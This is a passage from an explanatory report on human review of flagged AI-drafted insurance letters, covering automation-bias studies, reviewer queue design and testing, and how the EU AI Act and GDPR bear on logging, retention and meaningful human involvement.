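Someone has to review overrides to tell which were appropriate. In a 2014 study of outpatient clinics, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians had overridden just over half of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers examined a sample of these overrides and considered only about half of them appropriate.

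The number of alerts also seems to matter. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. The researchers observed ordinary work and didn't assign alerts at random, so busy visits with complicated patients may explain part of the drop.

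Drug alerts differ greatly from the insurer's queue because they interrupt a doctor who has already chosen a drug and wants to get on with the visit. The insurer's reviewer didn't write the letter and has no other task at that moment, so has less reason to defend the draft. But the reviewer does nothing else for six hours, whereas a doctor sees alerts between other kinds of work.

### Experiments on people who check AI output

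Most experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, show people an AI's answer without flagging where the problem might be. The task is similar to reviewing the insurer's queue, but these experiments don't test that queue directly.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a large one with 2,784 people in the United States. The participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had in fact set the figures by hand, so they knew exactly which were wrong. Everyone saw ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. How many people noticed depended on the kind of error:

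| What was wrong with the figure | Share of checks that caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the table, but for the wrong year or type of emission | About 77% |
| A figure that broke one of the rules in the instructions | 31% |

The rules were printed at the bottom of every screen, so people could have looked them up. Draft 4711 is most like the last row of the table. Its £1,240 is the correct total of two figures in the claim file, so a reviewer will see the mistake only by applying the rule that the insurer doesn't pay for the same car hire twice.

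Reviewers who did as well as these participants would approve about 32 of the insurer's 180 bad drafts that day if every error was a slip, and about 124 if every error needed a rule. Both are more than the 20 the guardrail misses. In the earlier cost comparison, holding a draft was cheaper than discarding it only if reviewers missed fewer than about 15% of the bad ones, and the participants missed 18% even when the errors were slips.

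Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. The people who had to type accepted more wrong figures, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite in the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence of automation bias. But the typing group also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66%. Requiring typing would still be a bad trade for the insurer, since a wrong promise costs far more than an unnecessary correction.

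A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, and neither did whether the first three tables were all correct or all wrong. But people who were sceptical about AI were more accurate, and those who liked it accepted more errors. Fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey on attitudes, however.

More time doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after discussing the question with the AI. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of them.

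In the second study, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They were right 73% to 74% of the time, while the AI was again right 75% of the time. After their research they were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that people took anything that supported part of the AI's answer as support for its conclusion. Similarly, a reviewer of Draft 4711 who finds £900 and £340 in the file may assume the letter is correct and stop checking.

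Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers, and two scored lower than almost all the freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the answer helps, but their results suggest that seeing the AI's answer made people's scores more similar.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran an experiment in which 350 people labeled texts, and found that AI suggestions made them more confident but no faster. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on hiring decisions and found that biased recommendations could influence even people who thought the recommendations were poor.

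Interviews give some idea of how this happens at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, talked to 17 developers who use AI agents to write software. The developers rarely watched the agents work and mostly checked the result afterwards, with the help of four shortcuts:

- If the agent's plan looked good, they assumed that the agent had followed it.
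- If the code passed its tests, they assumed that it was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- In an area they didn't know, they trusted the agent.

One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to the amount of reading required, not to laziness. Agents produce more code than anyone can read closely, and developers have to read it again each time the agent corrects it. The second shortcut is a particular risk for the insurer because its software reruns the checks on every edited letter, and a reviewer who sees the new version pass may approve it without rereading it.

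It isn't obvious how these results apply to flagged drafts. The insurer's reviewer gets two conflicting signals, because the model wrote £1,240 and the guardrail flagged it. Automation bias could lead the reviewer to trust the flag and delete a sum that the customer is owed. After a week in which 69% of flags were false, it could just as easily lead the reviewer to trust the model. To find out which is happening, an insurer has to measure how often reviewers delete correct figures and how often they approve wrong ones.

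### Can human review make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 such policies, which depend on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and cites a large body of research in which people couldn't do so reliably. The policies therefore don't provide the protection they are meant to provide. But because they seem to, they make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, and they shift the blame for its errors to the staff who were supposed to catch them.

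This could easily happen at the insurer. Its managers should worry about a model that writes 200 bad letters a day, but they might be reassured to hear that a person reviews every flagged letter. When a customer still receives a wrong promise, the log lists the reviewer, who had four minutes to catch the error.

Escobar-Planas and Hupont's experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany supports Green's first point. The professionals were as likely to follow advice from an AI that discriminated as from one designed to be fair, and their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

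Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. Green doesn't conclude that people should stop checking.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept most of the criticism and try to say what good oversight would involve. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the power to do it. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they spread the work over at least three layers, so the reviewer isn't the only protection against a bad model. At the insurer, a reviewer would correct individual letters, an engineer would look for patterns across thousands of them and change the model or the checks,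 and a compliance officer could require changes.

Naito argues that when failures cause serious harm, imperfect review matters even if the AI makes mistakes less often than people did, because the number of failures counts and not the rate. If the insurer's staff used to write 2,000 letters a day and got 2% of them wrong, 40 customers a day received a bad letter. A model that gets only 0.5% wrong but writes 20,000 letters a day produces 100 bad letters. This comparison leaves out the customers who previously got no reply, for whom a letter that is almost certainly right may be an improvement.

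Green's criticism also applies less directly to a queue of flagged drafts than to many of the government systems in the survey, because the drafts are easier to check. A reviewer can look up whether the insurer has paid for a hire car, but nobody can easily check a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime. This makes the insurer's review more likely to work. The insurer can also easily provide the evidence Green demands by counting how many known errors its reviewers catch.

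### What the reviewer sees first

With four reviewers and 576 flags, the order of the queue determines which drafts the reviewers read before their deadlines. If the order is random, the 360 drafts they reach will include about 112 of the 180 bad ones. If the insurer could score drafts well enough to put 90% of the bad ones in the first 360, the reviewers would see 162. The order should reflect the amount at stake as well as the likelihood of an error, so that reviewers check a doubtful figure of £12,400 before one of £12.

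Evidence from hospitals partly supports ranking alerts by severity. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information on drug interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity and the other showed them all in the same way. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software didn't let doctors continue with both drugs, so the 100% doesn't show that they paid more attention.

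Bhavsar recommends automating cases where the guardrail is very confident either way and sending only the uncertain ones to people. In Bhavsar's example, 8% of cases are uncertain. For the insurer, that would mean 1,600 drafts and 107 hours of reading a day, so it would have to set the confidence thresholds by how many drafts its reviewers can handle. Bhavsar makes the same calculation for a company that gets 100,000 requests a day and can review 500, so it can send reviewers at most 0.5% of them.

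A reviewer also needs to know why the software stopped the draft. The message "Failed: sum_in_claim_file" leaves the reviewer to do most of the checking. A more useful screen would show the sentence containing £1,240 beside the £900 repair bill, the £340 car hire bill and the record of the earlier payment. The 31% in the emissions experiment suggests that people need most help with errors that depend on a rule, so the screen should also show the relevant rule beside the facts it applies to.

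Extra information doesn't always help reviewers. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave half of the freelancers a list of AI-written questions to research when checking the AI's answer. The list didn't help, and in the first group of 67 people, those who received it did slightly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful. In the first study, people who instead read the AI's arguments for both possible answers did better when the AI was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

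For Draft 4711, the insurer could show reviewers the best argument for the £1,240 figure, which is that the two bills add up to it, and the best argument against it, which is that the insurer has already paid one of them. It could also ask reviewers to work out the sum from the claim file before they see the draft letter. This would prevent the draft from influencing them, but it takes longer, and nobody has tested it on a queue like this one.

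The emissions experiment suggests that reviewers will correct fewer drafts if approving takes one click and correcting means filling in a form. The insurer could ask reviewers for the correct sum in both cases, so that agreeing with the model takes as much effort as disagreeing.

### Testing reviewers with planted drafts

The insurer can measure how often reviewers miss errors by adding drafts with known errors to the queue. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar proposal, "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on AI, but they don't report any trial of it.

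Ten planted drafts a day would take 40 minutes of the reviewers' time and produce 200 results after 20 working days. If the reviewers had approved 40 of them, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, plus or minus about five or six percentage points. The insurer should also plant good drafts with a false flag, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The planted drafts need to look like real ones, since people may spot artificial errors more easily, as the AI auditors described earlier did. Using old drafts with confirmed errors avoids this problem. The mailing program must block planted drafts even if someone approves them. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which drafts are planted.

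Planted drafts are probably even more valuable in the samples of released letters. Nearly a third of the drafts in the queue are bad, so reviewers there have a reason to keep looking. Someone who reads 200 released letters will usually find no errors, and a few planted drafts would show whether that person is still paying attention.

### When a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers each independently miss 20% of errors, both will miss only 4% of them. Having the second reviewer read every draft would add 38.4 hours of work a day. The insurer could limit the second review to drafts that promise more than £1,000. If these make up a tenth of the queue, the extra reading would take less than four hours a day.

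Two reviewers are seldom independent. They have had the same training, they see the same screen, and the second may assume that the first was careful. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues compared pairs with individuals in a simulated flight task. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid, and just as likely to overlook a problem that the aid hadn't reported. Training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they overlooked unreported problems.

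The insurer should therefore hide the first decision from the second reviewer until both have decided. It could also pair people with different attitudes, since the sceptics in the emissions experiment caught more errors. Even independent reviewers don't help much with errors that most people miss. If each misses 69%, as with the errors that depended on a rule, both will miss about 48%. It would be better to have someone who knows the rules read the draft once.

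### Limits on the load

Hiring is the obvious answer to a long queue, but Naito shows that it only buys time if the work keeps growing by a percentage each year. Suppose that the queue grows by 30% a year. Doubling the number of reviewers then postpones the day on which it becomes too long by

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.3} \approx 2.6 \text{ years}$$

Slowing the load's growth has a much larger effect, and if the load stops growing, the problem doesn't return. Naito proposes capping the load that enters review and measuring it by features a program can count, such as document length, so that nobody has to judge the content first. In a simulation, the cap postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. The growth rates were assumptions, and in most runs the advantage disappeared if the cap's effect on the load faded within about six years.

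Naito writes about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like. The insurer has more control because it decides how many letters its model drafts. It could limit drafts to 90 per reviewer per day and, when the queue is full, stop using the model for the kinds of complaint that produce the most flags. Staff would write those replies themselves, which is slow, but someone would have thought about each one.

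Improving the check is often the cheapest way to reduce the load. If the insurer lowered its false-positive rate from 2% to 1%, the queue would shrink by 198 drafts and the reviewers would save more than 13 hours a day, about the work of two people. The 180 bad drafts would all stay in the queue if the new check still caught them.

### Authority to reject

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions an overseer must meet: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which tiredness can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. These conditions come from a philosophical analysis, not an experiment, but a reviewer who lacks any one of them is unlikely to stop a bad letter.

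Faas and colleagues' own workshops show how a badly designed task can undermine the last two. They gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for two sets of 41 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted their responsibilities clearly explained and a chance to confer with colleagues. The researchers asked what the experts needed but didn't measure whether meeting those needs would help them find more errors.

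A reviewer at the insurer may not be able to use the "reject" button freely. If a manager expects 15 decisions an hour and a rejection means writing a new letter, every rejection puts the reviewer behind. If the sales department can overrule a rejection but never has to explain an approval, reviewers will soon learn that approving causes less trouble. The insurer should count the time for rewriting a letter separately, protect reviewers who reject a draft in good faith, and record who overrules them and why.

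Reviewers also need a way to stop a recurring fault. The reviewer who corrects Draft 4711 may find the same double payment in 30 other drafts that morning. Correcting them one by one would take two hours, and more would arrive in the afternoon. A senior reviewer should be able to pause all letters about car hire until an engineer has added a check for earlier payments.

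## What do AI and privacy laws require of these records?

Two European Union laws place competing demands on the insurer. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some AI systems to log events and the organisations behind them to keep the logs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits how much personal data an organisation may store and for how long.

### Which systems need logs

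The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the insurer's letter writer probably isn't one. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk systems, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. For insurers, the Act itself lists pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, not replies to complaints about car repairs.

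A company based outside the EU also comes under the AI Act if people use its system's output inside the EU, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

Suppose the insurer starts selling health cover in Ireland and builds a second system, in which a language model assesses each applicant's risk and drafts the reply. This system would be high-risk under the Act. The insurer would have both the duties the Act gives to a provider, which develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and those it gives to a deployer, which uses the system.

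Buying the language model from another company wouldn't change this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that whoever builds a high-risk system around someone else's model is responsible for the system's final compliance. The researchers, who worked with a bank on a recruitment system, warn that the builder may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier.

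### Logging, oversight and retention in the AI Act

Four articles of the Act bear on unresolved failures:

| Article | Who has the duty | What the article requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Which events, for most systems |
| 14 | Provider, through the design | People can oversee the system and override its output | Whether an output has to wait for them |
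| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Whether the logs contain the output's text |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months | The same |

According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after its release, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

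The article specifies the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example from camera images). Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 14 also requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a review queue, and it doesn't apply to letters.

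Under Article 14, the overseer of any high-risk system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and stop the system safely, according to the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal. The overseer must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation.

That last power is of little use once an applicant has read a refusal and bought cover elsewhere, so holding a doubtful refusal until someone has checked it is a sensible way to comply with Article 14. The insurer could also comply without a queue of flagged drafts, by having a member of staff decide every application with the model's assessment as advice.

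None of the four articles mentions guardrails, failed checks or review queues. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change their wording. Its preamble mentions "runtime prompt guardrails", but only as one possible safeguard under a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

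The retention duty in Articles 19 and 26 is also limited to logs that the system generates automatically and that the organisation controls. If the insurer's reviewers record their decisions in a separate case-management program, those decisions might fall outside the duty. They are the best evidence of oversight, so it would be safer to treat them as part of the log.

### Which unresolved failures count as events

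Since the Act doesn't list the events, the provider has to choose them and be able to defend the choice. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, suggests in a non-binding guide that the provider go through its list of measures against risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and decide for each one whether it needs a record as evidence. A guardrail is often such a measure, so a provider using this method has to decide what to record when one fails.

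For the health-cover system, the answers might be:

| Failure | Relevant to risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment relies on a diagnosis that isn't in the applicant's file, and two repairs fail | Yes | The applicant could lose cover because of an invented illness |
| The check for discrimination crashes | Yes | The system was running without one of its safeguards |
| A reviewer approves an assessment that a check flagged | Yes | Either the check or the reviewer was wrong |
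| False positives double after a model update | Yes, as a pattern | The provider has to monitor how the system performs |
| A reply has a stiff greeting | No | It has no effect on anyone's health, safety or rights |

Article 12 covers situations that "may result" in a risk, so a bad assessment may still need to be recorded even if a guardrail stops it. A model that invents a diagnosis and repeats it after two corrections may do so again in words the check doesn't recognise.

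The crashed check is a less obvious case, because nothing visibly happened. The draft logging standard *prEN 18229-1*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), supports recording it. The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't occur, and a verdict that never arrived fits this definition well.

Draft 4711 probably wouldn't count even if the letter writer were high-risk. The same draft guidance treats financial or other damage to property as harm only if it can lead to injury or interfere with someone's fundamental rights. A wrong promise of £1,240 costs the insurer money but seems unlikely to do either. The insurer still has good business reasons to log it.

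Holding a draft can also keep a failure from becoming a "serious incident", which the provider must report to the authorities. The Act defines these incidents by their results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory refusal may have such a result if it reaches an applicant, but not if it never leaves the review queue.

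### The timetable

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, without the main high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on AI systems for intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
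| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, credit scoring and health insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules are more lenient for older private systems. If the insurer puts its health-cover system into service in November 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply until the insurer significantly changes the system's design. Replacing the language model would probably count. This leniency gives companies a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, even when a system's guardrails need regular correction.

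### Two draft standards on logging

A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Two standards should eventually cover Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how AI systems log events, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it and connects it to the Act.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, already lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but lists its European edition as a final draft. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and its edition of ISO/IEC 24970 two weeks later, about six months before the first high-risk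 duties apply.

That schedule could easily slip. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

The drafts are still useful for designing an audit event. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the version that national bodies voted on last winter, groups logging triggers into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Its examples of events include a user override. The provider must document how it chose the events, how long it keeps them, and what the system does if the log's memory fills up.

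VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists what the record of an error should include under the same draft: the failed operation, any retries, the fallback, what the user was told, and whether the problem went to a person. The insurer's event for Draft 4711 contains nearly the same facts but lacks the notice to the customer, which the insurer should add.

Under the European draft, which goes further on what the log is for, someone should be able to reconstruct how the system was working in enough detail to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. Records like nr-llm's old entries, in which a policy denial looked like a server crash, would fail that test. Both drafts cover only recording, so a provider that followed them fully would still have to decide for itself whether to hold an output.

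### Why flagged drafts need extra protection

Under the amended AI Act, the GDPR still applies to any personal data in these logs. The GDPR requires an organisation to have a specific purpose for storing personal data, store only what that purpose requires, and delete or anonymise the data when the purpose ends. The rules are stricter for some data, such as health data. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

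Flagged drafts are unusually sensitive because many guardrails look for private information. Suppose a privacy check stops Draft 5302, in which the model tells one customer about another's depression. Holding the draft prevents a disclosure that the insurer might have had to report to the data protection regulator within 72 hours. But if the insurer keeps every such draft indefinitely, anyone who breaks into the review queue can read the private information in all of them.

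### Full text, redacted text or a hash

| What the insurer stores | What a reviewer can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Check every fact, correct the letter and release it | Anyone with access can read private details |
| Redacted text | See what kind of data caused the failure and judge the rest of the letter | The missing words may be the ones that matter, and redaction can overlook others |
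| Hash only | Confirm that a copy from elsewhere is identical | Nobody can review the letter |

Redaction works for Draft 5302. If the screen shows "[health data about another customer]" in place of the diagnosis, the reviewer knows the letter can't go out and doesn't need to learn what the illness is. Redaction doesn't work for Draft 4711, because the disputed sum is the reason for the review and the reviewer has to compare it with the two bills.

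A hash can still expose private information if the original text is predictable. Suppose an intruder has the hash of a standard letter and knows the wording and the customer's name, but not the sum. There are a million possible sums up to £10,000, counting in pence. A laptop can hash a million versions of the letter within seconds, and the version with the matching hash reveals the sum.

The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random number *r* to each draft before hashing it:

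$$h = \text{SHA-256}(r, \text{text})$$

The insurer stores *r* with the text and only *h* in the audit log. When it deletes the text, it also deletes *r*, so nobody can then test guesses against *h*. The log's hash chain still verifies because no event has changed. But if the customer produces a printed copy two years later, the insurer can no longer use *h* to prove that the copy is genuine.

No single form of record suits every purpose, so the insurer should keep a separate one for each. Reviewers need the full text of most drafts for a few days. Auditors need the record of the event for years, but seldom need the letter itself. Engineers who look at traces usually don't need names or amounts of money.

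Some software already keeps content out of traces and logs by default. Microsoft's guardrail spans, described earlier, include text only if a developer allows it. The documentation for llmshieldr, a guardrail library for the R programming language, warns that its audit logs can contain sensitive prompts and outputs. The sample record in the documentation includes the message "Contact [REDACTED] for details" and the rule that matched, but its raw output field is empty.

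That record is enough to count failures, but a reviewer couldn't tell from it whether the hidden address belonged to a customer or to the company's own help desk. If it belonged to the help desk, the failure was a false positive. A team that relies on such defaults therefore needs a separate, protected store for the drafts it intends to review.

Repeating the diagnosis from Draft 5302 in the event's `reason` field can undo all of this, so a fixed code, such as `other_customer_health_data`, is safer there than free text.

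### Access, retention and deletion

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires an organisation to protect logged information according to the different purposes people use it for. At the insurer, a reviewer could open the drafts assigned to them, and an engineer could search events without their text. An auditor could have access to both the drafts and the events during an audit. According to VDE's summary, outsiders should receive logs only if they can keep them secure and delete them afterwards.

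The log also contains personal data about staff, such as the seven minutes reviewer 208 spent on Draft 4711. A manager could use thousands of such records to rank reviewers by speed, and reviewers who expect this have a reason to approve drafts quickly. The insurer should decide in advance who may see individual times and for what purpose, and tell the reviewers.

Different records need different retention periods. The insurer might choose these:

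| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The letter as sent | Six years | In England, a customer usually has six years to sue over a contract |
| Draft 4711 and its failed versions | Three months after the complaint closes | Staff may need to explain the failure or improve the check |
| Draft 5302 | Until someone has found the cause, and at most 30 days | The insurer has no later use for the diagnosis |
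| Audit events without the text | Six years | They show who approved the letter and why |
| Logs of the health-cover system | At least six months, and probably several years | An applicant may discover unfair treatment long after a refusal |

Only the six-month minimum comes from the AI Act. Financial institutions may have to keep those logs longer, with the records that financial services law already requires. Where harm is irreversible, the European draft standard would also extend the period until someone can identify and trace the harm. The other periods are judgements that the insurer has to justify. Copying GOV.UK Chat's 12 months wouldn't be safe, since the insurer keeps its records for different reasons.

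A customer can ask the insurer to delete their data before these periods end. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The insurer could keep the letter and its events while a lawsuit is possible, but would need a separate reason to keep the failed versions. When it deletes data, it must also delete any copies, which are easy to forget. Draft 4711 might also be in a backup, a cache, the outbox, and the set of old drafts the insurer uses to test its reviewers.

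Customers can also ask for a copy of their data. That copy could well include a held draft and the reviewer's notes, so the customer in this case might learn that the model had first offered £1,240. Reviewers should write their notes knowing that the customer may read them.

The insurer also needs a way to turn off automatic deletion. The amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to retain data, and courts can do the same in a dispute. The AI Office mainly supervises very large online platforms and companies that develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, so the insurer is more likely to receive such an order from a court.

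### When a review counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of health cover would almost certainly qualify. A reply to a complaint qualifies only if the model has decided something important, such as how much the customer gets. If a claims handler has already set the sum and the model only writes the letter, a person has made the decision.

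The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Decisions based on health data need further justification, usually explicit consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make the contract exception easier to use.

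On the Monday described earlier, the insurer released 19,424 letters that nobody had read. If the model had decided those complaints, each decision would be solely automated, however carefully people reviewed the 566 letters in the review queue. A guardrail can also make a solely automated decision itself. If a check blocks a payment and the system discards the request, a customer loses money because of a decision that no person has seen.

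When people do review drafts, guidelines finalized in 2018 by the EU's data protection authorities require the oversight to be meaningful, so clicking "Approve" isn't necessarily enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. This would rule out a reviewer who sees the letter but not the claim file, or who can approve drafts but needs a manager's permission to reject them.

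In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The model's risk assessment in the health-cover system could also count as an automated decision if the staff who sign the letters almost always follow it.

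The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected possible fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found too little evidence that their review had been more than symbolic. An organisation that relies on human review therefore has to be able to prove that the review took place.

Audit events can supply some of that proof. For Draft 4711, they show that the review took seven minutes and that the reviewer corrected a sum. A log in which one person approves 200 refusals an hour would be evidence that the review wasn't meaningful. The law doesn't require reviewers to be right every time, so a review can be meaningful in the legal sense and still miss many errors.

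British law now differs from the EU's on this point. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with a rule that treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations can make most such decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use health data and other especially sensitive information. The insurer could therefore let its model settle British complaints about car repairs with these safeguards, but would need a stronger legal basis to let the model decide on health cover in either country.
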